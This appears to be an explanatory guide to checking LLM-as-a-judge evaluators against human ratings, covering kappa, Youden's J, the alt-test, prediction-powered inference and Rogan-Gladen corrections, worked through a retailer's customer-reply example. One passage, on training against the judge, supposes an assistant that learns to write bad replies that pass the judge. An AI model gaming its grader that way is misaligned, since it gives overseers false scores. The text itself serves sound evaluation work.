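| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 142 | 24 | 166 |
| Judge: bad | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

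The judge and the staff agree on 142 + 28 = 170 replies, or 85%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a similar median agreement rate, 83%, in 13 studies that compared judges with experts, with rates ranging from 66% to 96%.

But a judge that rated every reply good would agree with the staff on 148 of the 200, or 74%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The judge rates 83% of replies good and the staff rate 74% good, so chance agreement is 0.83 × 0.74 + 0.17 × 0.26 = 0.658. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.658)/(1 − 0.658) = 0.56, which is 29 points below the raw agreement of 85%. Norman and colleagues found larger gaps on MT-Bench, where every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement.

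Kappa still doesn't say which kind of mistake the judge makes. For that, the retailer needs two separate rates:

- sensitivity, the share of truly good replies that the judge calls good: 142/148 = 0.96;
- specificity, the share of truly bad replies that the judge calls bad: 28/52 = 0.54.

The judge almost never rejects a good reply, but it misses 24 of the 52 bad ones. If the retailer sent customers only the replies the judge passed, about one in seven would still be bad (24 of 166).

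Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.96 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.50.

J equals the share of good replies that the judge passes minus the share of bad replies that it passes, here 96% minus 46%, or 0.5. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that ignores the reply has a J of 0, whether it passes everything or passes replies at random. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured difference between two systems is the real difference multiplied by J, so a ten-point improvement in the assistant will show up as only five points.

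Unlike raw agreement and kappa, J does not depend on how common bad replies are. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, graded an assistant whose replies were 95% good. Agreement would rise to 94% even though the judge had not improved, kappa would fall to 0.43, and J would still be 0.50.

The judge rates 83% of replies good and the staff rate 74% good, so the judge's bias is plus nine points. Agreement of 85% is compatible with any bias from minus 15 to plus 15 points, depending on how many of the 15% of errors are bad replies rated good and how many are good replies rated bad.

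Real judges can err in either direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between an LLM judge and people on answers to legal questions, close to the retailer's figure. But this judge wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. Its sensitivity was 0.85, its specificity 0.97, its J 0.82 and its bias about minus ten points. Many of the wrongly failed answers were probably correct but not specific enough for the judge. This judge would be much better than the retailer's at keeping bad answers from customers, but it would send more good ones to staff for checking.

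When nearly all outputs get the same rating, raw agreement can favour a useless judge. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the experts' median rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of 1,600 summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them on 86%. The models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched them on only 13% and 25%, usually because they gave lower scores. Yet both models' unrounded scores had a modest positive correlation with the experts' ratings, so unlike a constant 5, they held some information about which summaries were better.

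A current model can largely agree with human raters about which work is better and still give much lower grades. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared several models with teaching assistants who had marked 56 student projects. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus 5.5's marks averaged 41 points below the assistants' marks but had the highest correlation with them, at 0.74. Haiku 4.5's marks averaged only six points below but had the lowest correlation, at 0.46. The models had no report of what happened when the code ran and used a slightly different rubric, which may partly explain their low marks.

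The retailer's own figures are also uncertain. The estimate of the judge's specificity comes from only 52 bad replies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.67. Doubling the sample would narrow the interval by less than a third. When ratings are expensive, evaluators can choose more carefully which items people rate. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) have other language models score all the items first. They then draw 20 random subsets and send people the one on which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to its value on the full set. This method needed about a third fewer human ratings than random selection to estimate the judge's correlation with people equally well. It depends on the other models being a useful guide to how people would rate, and it estimates correlations and similar coefficients, not specificity.

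### Comparing the judge with another person

Whether 85% is good also depends on how often people agree with each other. It is as good as anyone could expect if two members of staff agree on 80% of replies, but poor if they agree on 97%.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained an experimental grader, which it describes as limited, to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If guessing would give 50% agreement, the grader is 16 points above chance and the experts are 21 points above, so the grader's margin over chance is about three-quarters of the experts'.

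*MKA* (2026) used the same measure on professional tasks with much more objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was within a stated tolerance. Its judge agreed with people on 96.2% of criteria, and people agreed with each other on 99.8%. This judge is far more accurate than GDPval's but a worse substitute for a person. It disagreed with people on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% on which people disagreed with each other. For GDPval's judge, that ratio was about 1.2.

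An overall average can also combine clear items with contested ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore groups items by how much the human raters agreed before comparing the raters with a judge. A judge that disagrees with a unanimous panel is usually wrong, but one that disagrees with two raters out of three may not be. Guerdan and colleagues showed that the comparison can even favour the wrong judge if raters had to choose a single label for ambiguous items.

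### The alt-test

Two statistical tests turn the comparison with people into a yes/no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the judge agrees with a group of raters about as well as one of the group's own members does. At least three people label a shared set of items, usually 50 to 100. The alt-test then works like this:

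1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, measure how well that rater's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and how well the judge's label does.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
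5. Repeat this for every rater and adjust for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 replies the judge matches the other staff better than one employee does on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge's share is 0.85 and the employee's is 0.90. With an ε of 0.15, the judge's share has to exceed 0.75, and the difference is significant before adjusting for several tests (p ≈ 0.02). With an ε of 0.1, it has to exceed 0.80, and the evidence is too weak (p ≈ 0.16). In the first case, the judge passes even though the employee did better than it more often than worse. A retailer may accept that to save money, but a hospital using the larger allowance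 for experts would need a better reason.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with some prompt. With a plain prompt, none of the models passed on a set of comparisons from MT-Bench. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now outdated.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test compares the judge with particular people, which is difficult when hundreds of crowd workers each label a few items. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version that doesn't need to know who gave each rating. The team includes all three creators of the alt-test. Each item needs at least three human ratings, and the procedure is:

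1. Draw a random sample of items, as many as there are in the set, allowing repeats.
2. Pick three human ratings at random for each item drawn.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three ratings with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel (*R*ₕ) and the mixed panel (*R*ₘ).
5. Calculate *R*ₘ − *R*ₕ + 0.1(1 − *R*ₕ). The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to rise by a tenth.
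6. Repeat all of this, for example 300 times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 when the judge joins the panel. If their alpha is 0.90, it has to stay above 0.89. The test is therefore stricter where people agree more. Repeating the draw shows how much the result could vary by chance. With too few items, a judge can fail even if its average result is good.

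Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the right answers. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges at either size. One real dataset, of labelled photographs, also has known answers. On that dataset, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

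Across 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). When Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt for each dataset, 95 pairings passed (47%). Some of the additional passes may be luck, because a judge with up to five prompts has up to five chances to pass. An evaluator who tries several prompts should confirm the best one on new items.

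Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets. On one of these, about loneliness, human raters had an alpha of 0.90, while the best mixed panel reached 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Judges that passed with 300 items could typically have passed with about 100.

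The retailer can't run either test on its 200 replies if it kept only one combined label per reply. Three ratings on each of 100 replies, 300 in total, would be enough to start with.

A pass also applies only to the mixed panel, where two people for every judge can partly offset its errors. If the retailer then drops its staff, no one is left to offset them. The test can't find mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. It is also not very informative when people barely agree, since even random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running it only when alpha is at least 0.2.

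An automated judge can pass the test on a whole panel of raters but still be a poor substitute for some of them. On a dataset about conversation safety, four models passed when raters from all backgrounds were pooled. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### One judge, many qualities

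An automated judge that is reliable on one criterion may be unreliable on another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 qualities, and the researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

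The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts. For individual qualities, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86:

| Quality | Between pairs of experts | Between the judge and the experts' median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 |
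| Relevance of the response | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

The experts and the judge both did well on qualities with visible signs, such as asking questions. On fluency, pairs of experts had kappas between 0.11 and 0.41, so the judge's 0.27 may reflect an unclear question. On dismissed emotions, the experts agreed with each other moderately well but the judge did not agree with them, which is a fault in the judge. Missing a case of dismissed emotions could also do more harm than missing a case of any other quality in the table.

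The table slightly overstates how well the judge does relative to the experts. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than the individual ratings they used to compare experts with each other. The experts also had little or no training in the rating scheme, and might have agreed with each other more if they had been trained.

Other studies have found a similar range. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, the three judges' kappas with human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. Calderon and colleagues found that every model they tested on images of skin lesions passed the alt-test on colour but that models struggled with shape. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric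 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' and people's ratings of single responses correlated at 0.60 for how guarded a model was and 0.14 for how deferential it was.

The retailer would therefore make a separate table for each criterion in its rubric. It may find that the judge can check whether a reply gives an arrival time but not whether it dismisses a complaint. Staff could then rate replies only on the second criterion.

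### When to test again

A validation result applies to a particular judge, rubric and kind of output. When one of them changes, the retailer needs to know which of its old human ratings it can still use.

**A new judge** needs a new comparison, even if it is a stronger model from the same developer. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank could change by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a good result elsewhere is a weak guide. This case takes the least work because the replies and the human labels haven't changed. The retailer can run the new judge on the same 200 replies and fill in the table again.

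Staff can keep using the old ratings if the retailer only rewords the judge's instructions, but they have to rate the replies again if it changes what counts as a good reply, for example by requiring an apology.

A new system needs new replies and new human ratings, because the judge's bias depends on the share of good replies, even if its error rates stay the same. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.54, the judge overrates an assistant whose replies are 74% good by nine percentage points. It would overrate one with 50% good replies by 21 points and one with 90% by only one point. Subtracting nine points from every assistant's score would therefore be wrong.

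The error rates may change too. *BenGER* (2026) applied the alt-test to the grading of answers to German legal problems, with a single expert as the reference. On answers written by people, GPT-5.4-mini won 60% of its comparisons with human graders, enough to pass. On answers written by language models, it won none, and its correlation with human grades for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Validating the judge only on old exam scripts would not have revealed this drop.

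A judge can also become less accurate as the systems it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems. Judges trained on older models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Training them on the newer answers recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges were small models, and a large model not specially trained as a judge may be affected differently.

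The judge's scores deserve the most suspicion after **training against the judge**. Suppose the retailer tunes its assistant to score well with the judge, and the judged share of good replies rises from 83% to 93%. The assistant may have improved, but the same rise would appear if the true share were still 74% and the assistant had learned to write bad replies that get past the judge, so that 85% of them passed instead of 46%. The retailer can't distinguish these cases using the old 200 replies, which predate the training. Staff would have to label a random sample of the new replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the retailer would have to keep those labels out of any further training.

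## Estimating quality from many automated scores and a few human ratings

The retailer can use its 200 staff-rated replies both to test the LLM judge and to correct the judge's scores on replies that nobody has rated. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 more replies from the same assistant and passes 82%. On the 200 staff-rated replies, the judge passed 83% while staff passed 74%, so the true share of good replies among the new ones is probably well below 82%.

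Having the judge grade more replies wouldn't correct for its mistakes. With 2,000 replies, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is only 0.009, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 84%. But that interval is for the share of replies the judge passes, which can differ from the share that are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals calculated from its raw verdicts almost never contained the true share of good answers, except at the few values of that share where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

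### Prediction-powered inference

The average human rating equals the average judge score plus the average gap between the two. The retailer can estimate the judge's average from the many replies that only the judge has graded, and the gap from the few that staff have graded too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientific data such as astronomical and genomic measurements. If *Y* is the human rating of a reply (1 for good, 0 for bad) and *F* is the judge's score, the estimate is

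mean of *F* on the new replies + mean of (*Y* − *F*) on the calibration replies = 0.82 + (0.74 − 0.83) = 0.73.

The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is. Any average error raises or lowers both means of *F* equally, so it cancels. The judge's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. With *N* new replies and *n* calibration replies, the variance is

Var(*F*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n*.

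The first term is about 0.00007. For the second, *Y* − *F* is 1 on the six good replies that the judge failed, −1 on the 24 bad ones it passed, and 0 on the other 170. Its variance is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142, which gives 0.142/200 = 0.00071. The standard error is therefore √0.00078 = 0.028. The 200 human ratings alone have a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/200) = 0.031, so adding the judge's scores reduces the error slightly.

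A bad judge would have made the estimate less precise than one from the human ratings alone. If its verdicts had been coin tosses, the gap would have varied more than the human ratings do, and the standard error would have risen to 0.048.

### PPI++: giving the judge a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

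estimate = mean of *Y* + λ × (mean of *F* on the new replies − mean of *F* on the calibration replies).

With λ = 0, this is the average of the human ratings. With λ = 1, it is plain prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the retailer can choose the one with the smallest variance:

λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*F*)].

The staff and the judge both passed 142 of the 200 replies, or 71%, so the covariance is 0.71 − 0.74 × 0.83 = 0.0958. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411. The best weight is 0.0958/(1.1 × 0.1411) = 0.62, and the estimate is 0.74 + 0.62 × (0.82 − 0.83) = 0.734.

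With this weight, the variance is

(Var(*Y*)/*n*) × [1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. For the retailer, ρ² is 0.34. The standard error comes to 0.026, which is what about 289 human ratings would give without a judge. In other words, the judge makes the 200 ratings worth about 1.4 times as many. An unlimited number of judge scores would raise this only to 1/(1 − 0.34), or about 1.5 times.

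The tuned method gives a useless judge a weight near zero, so Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as essentially never worse than using the human ratings alone. This guarantee depends on having enough ratings to estimate the weight and to treat the errors as normally distributed, and a few dozen are too few to rely on for either.

### Rogan-Gladen: working backwards from the judge's error rates

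Epidemiologists met the same problem long before language models existed. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the retailer, the judge is the test. If a share θ of replies is good, the judge will pass

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

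The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.50 for this judge. With the unrounded rates, the estimate is (0.82 + 0.538 − 1)/0.498 = 0.72.

All three corrected estimates start from the 74% that staff measured. They differ in how much they subtract for the one-point fall in the judge's pass rate, from 83% on the calibration replies to 82% on the new ones. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts one point. PPI++ subtracts 0.62 points, because some of the fall is probably chance. Rogan-Gladen subtracts two points, because the pass rate from a judge with a J of 0.50 changes only half as much as the true pass rate.

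| Method | Estimate | Standard error | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0.74 | 0.031 | The 200 replies are a random sample of the assistant's replies |
| Judge alone | 0.82 | 0.009 | The judge's two kinds of error cancel out |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.73 | 0.028 | The 200 and the 2,000 replies are random samples of the same replies |
| PPI++ | 0.734 | 0.026 | The same |
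| Rogan-Gladen | 0.72 | 0.049 | The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets of replies |

Rogan-Gladen is less precise here than the human ratings alone. It uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that 74% of its replies were good. Lee and colleagues worked out when the method is more precise than human ratings alone, given unlimited judge scores. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it.

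Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan-Gladen still works when the share of good replies changes. Suppose a faulty update reduces the share to 50% but leaves the judge's error rates the same. The judge will then pass 71% of replies. With the old calibration set, plain prediction-powered inference gives 0.62 and PPI++ gives 0.67, while Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 0.50. The two prediction-powered methods fail because the judge's average error depends on the share of bad replies.

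New human ratings would correct the prediction-powered estimates, so the retailer should use PPI++ whenever staff can rate a random sample of the replies it wants to measure. If they can't, it should use Rogan-Gladen, but only if there is good reason to think the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate. If staff rated only the replies that customers complained about, every method in the table that relies on a random sample would give a misleading estimate.

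None of these corrections can remove errors in the human ratings. If staff systematically overlook false promises, the corrected score won't reflect them either.

### How many human ratings to collect

An evaluator can use the same variance formula before a study to decide how many ratings to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from *n*\*, the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge. With *N* judge scores in total, *n* of them on items that people also rate, the combined estimate is equally precise when

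1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) × [1 + ((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × (1 − *R*²)].

*R*² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores explain, which is the squared correlation. Solving for the number of human ratings gives

*n* = *n*\* × (1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n*\*/*N*).

Suppose that *n*\* is 200 and the judge's scores explain 70% of the variance. With 2,000 judge scores, the evaluator needs 200 × 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.1) = 64.5 human ratings, which rounds up to 65. More judge scores can reduce this number, but never below 200 × 0.3 = 60.

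The retailer's judge agrees with staff on 85% of replies but explains only 34% of the variance in their ratings. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings alone would take about 137 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores. Adding more judge scores could reduce the number of human ratings needed only to about 132. To explain 70% of the variance, a judge's scores would need a correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings, which is a demanding standard.

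Disagreement between people can make that standard impossible to meet. On the retailer's numeric scale, real differences between replies accounted for only 40% of the variation in single ratings, and the rest came from the raters. Even a judge whose scores matched every reply's true quality could explain no more than 40% of that variation, so matching the precision of 200 single ratings would still take at least 120 human ratings. Collecting three ratings per reply would raise the share a judge could explain to 67%, but the evaluator would still need 120 ratings in total, on 40 replies instead of 120.

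*R*² has to be estimated from a pilot or an earlier study, and if the estimate is too high, the new study will be too small. If the evaluator plans for 70% and the true value is 50%, the 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores will give the precision of about 126 human ratings, not 200. Planning with a value near the bottom of the pilot's confidence interval is safer.

Extra judge scores soon add little, especially when the judge is weak. In Kim's calculations for matching 100 human ratings, doubling the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if the judge explains 80% of the variance. If the judge explains 10%, the same doubling reduces the number only from 95 to 92.

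The gains from adding automated judgments also levelled off in Amazon's product search. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Human labels for 30 queries gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries, which cost $946, reduced it to 3.50, the same as labelling about 18 more queries by hand. The gains levelled off at around 100 judged queries for each human-labelled one, so 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

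### Sampling more where the judge is weak

A judge may be much better on some kinds of reply than on others. Human ratings add more information where the judge is weak, so the evaluator should collect more of them there. Suppose the retailer has 500 refund replies, on which the judge explains 80% of the variance in human ratings, and 500 complaint replies, on which it explains 30%. Kim calculates that matching the precision of 200 human ratings used without the judge takes at least 94 ratings, 33 on refunds and 61 on complaints. Collecting 150 on refunds and 45 on complaints would give the same precision but take 195 ratings, more than twice as many.

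If ratings vary by about the same amount in each group, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(1 − *R*²). The square root is √0.2 = 0.45 for refunds and √0.7 = 0.84 for complaints, so staff should rate nearly twice as large a share of the complaints. Each rating must then be weighted by the number of replies it represents, about 15 for a refund reply and eight for a complaint reply, or complaints will count too heavily in the average.

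The method needs modestly fewer ratings than a simple random sample: rating the same share of both groups would take about 101 ratings instead of 94. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when the judge explained 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, but just over 2% when it explained 60% and 30%. The method is worth using when the judge's reliability varies as widely as it did across the 21 qualities of supportive conversation. It also requires enough pilot ratings in every group to identify where the judge is weak.

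### Why the newest systems save the least

Evaluators most want help with newly released systems, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge helps least in this case. They considered yes/no scores and assumed that the judge agrees with the correct labels no more often than the system answers correctly. The squared correlation ρ² between the judge's scores and the human ratings then can't exceed one half. A judge multiplies the effective number of human ratings by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), so it can at best double that number. An evaluator who needs 200 human ratings without a judge will still need at least 100 with one.

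A judge can be right 90% of the time and still be bad at finding the few failures that determine the score. Suppose that 10 of a system's 100 answers are bad and that the judge makes ten mistakes. In the best case, it flags all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, the squared correlation with the human ratings is 0.44, and adding the judge's scores improves precision as much as collecting 1.8 times as many human ratings. If it instead misses five bad answers and flags five good ones, that factor drops to 1.25.

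The theorem sets an upper limit, and actual results can fall well below it. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes/no judgments, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often much lower. The models tested are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system, so it will still hold for better judges if the systems they grade improve just as fast.

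They also proved that an agreement rate of *r* still allows a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction, as in the retailer's case. If a judge has 85% agreement on each of two systems, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points. For systems one or two points apart, that guarantee would require agreement above 99%.

Even an unbiased judge with high agreement may not reduce the number of human ratings needed. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes a random 95% of them has no bias and agrees with people on about 90%, even though its verdicts are unrelated to quality.

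A judge can also rank better systems lower. Suppose a new model gives the same answers as an older one, except that it corrects some of the older model's mistakes. A judge that makes those same mistakes will mark the corrected answers wrong. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this by changing Claude Sonnet's wrong MMLU answers to right ones and scoring the result against GPT-4's answers. The score fell as they corrected more answers.

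Better statistical methods can't do much about the limit. For yes/no scores, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same random samples has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. A method can do better only by using more information or accepting some bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the judge's error rates and the system's failure rate together, but keep the error rates within a range suggested by the human-rated items. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human ratings. With many ratings, the bias can outweigh the benefit if the allowed range is wrong.

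The factor-two limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum factor rises to four. A judge that can look up refund dates in the account record has this kind of advantage. The limit also doesn't apply to the retailer's judge, which disagrees with staff on only 15% of replies, while 26% of the assistant's replies are bad. Adding this judge is still equivalent to having only 1.4 times as many human ratings, because most of its mistakes are passing bad replies.

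### Reusing one system's calibration set for another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then using them in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every version of an assistant, can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which version is better. Reusing the measurements would save the retailer the expense of rating 200 replies from each new version, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across versions.

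Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But Rogan-Gladen estimates based on one shared calibration set placed it 33.0 points behind Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge and 21.8 points behind with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

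Dividing by J magnifies any such difference. Suppose a second version of the retailer's assistant is also 74% good, but its bad replies are more persuasive, so the judge passes 56% of them instead of 46%. The judge's pass rate rises from 83% to 85.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the old error rates, turns this false gain of 2.6 points into one of 5.2. If J were 0.1, the same 2.6 points would become 26.

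Giving each model its own calibration set avoided the confident wrong answers but didn't make the biology comparison reliable. Rogan-Gladen's intervals became too wide to use, with one running from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ is unbiased over repeated samples, so part of that error may come from how Fiedler happened to divide the questions.

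Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share a calibration set. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, for example, the two models were nearly tied and the differences in J could have been due to chance, but the shared calibration set put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Estimating J also requires human labels for each system, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

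### Comparing and ranking systems

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can apply prediction-powered inference to the difference between their scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when automated scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and automated score differences. If the correlation is 0.6, the evaluator needs about 36% fewer human ratings for the same precision.

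A judge can therefore be useful for a comparison even if its individual scores are far too high, as long as it scores the better system higher on each question. A metric that consistently scores the worse answer higher is also useful, because its weight becomes negative and reverses the direction of its scores. Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six sets of WMT translation ratings and found that having both systems translate the same texts was generally more efficient than using different texts. They also provide a test for small samples that doesn't rely on normally distributed errors.

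Public leaderboards need a further adjustment because they don't compare systems at random. A site like Chatbot Arena may show voters the leading models more often, or pairs whose order is still in doubt. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) published a method that accounts for this, PP-Rank, in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. PP-Rank combines human votes with an LLM judge's predictions on prompts that nobody has voted on, then estimates Bradley-Terry strengths. It weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 20% chance.

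Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. The results depended on both the choice of pairs and the judge:

- With human votes alone on randomly chosen pairs, they could confidently identify the best model in 38% of trials.
- Choosing pairs that might settle the question raised this to 52%.
- Adding the judge raised it to 74%.

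In another test, which concentrated on the leading models, PP-Rank's estimates of strength had a squared error 35.6% lower than estimates from human votes alone, about the same reduction as collecting 1.55 times as many votes. Under the same conditions, ordinary PPI++ produced 90% intervals that almost never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models.

The votes in these tests came from a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences. A judge may predict another program's choices more easily than real people's, so the gains on a public site could be smaller. Sargent and colleagues also proved that if a site stops asking people about a pair, it can't estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision, however good the judge is, because individual preferences are never fully predictable.

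Using no human ratings is even worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts to correct a judge's bias toward long or elaborate answers using only its own comparisons. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may simply favor elaboration, and more comparisons can't show which, because both explanations predict the same results. An evaluator needs some trusted labels, or pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in elaboration. Corrections that assumed elaboration was unrelated to quality greatly improved the rankings of five cheap judges when that assumption was true, but didn't help leading models, which showed little of this bias.

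### Replacing people, helping them or expecting little

Evaluators disagree about how much an LLM judge can reduce the need for human ratings. They commonly let the judge replace human raters once it has passed a test of agreement with them. Kim and Gao and colleagues instead treat the judge as a way to get more information from human ratings. Dorner and colleagues expect it to do little to reduce the number of human ratings needed for the newest models.

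Replacing human ratings with a judge's scores is hardest to defend when the evaluator needs to know a system's level of quality. The retailer has already paid for 200 human ratings, and using them to correct the judge costs nothing more. If it discards them after the agreement test, its estimate will look very precise but be about nine points too high. At Amazon, the judge's uncorrected scores could not distinguish three versions of a search system. Once corrected using 100 human labels, the scores gave a ranking that a live trial later confirmed. The winning version raised daily sales by about 4%.

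Relying on the automated judge alone is easier to justify during development, when a team may test dozens of versions a day and can't have people rate each one. The judge can rule out the clearly worse versions and people can rate the rest, as long as the team has some evidence that the judge treats all versions alike.

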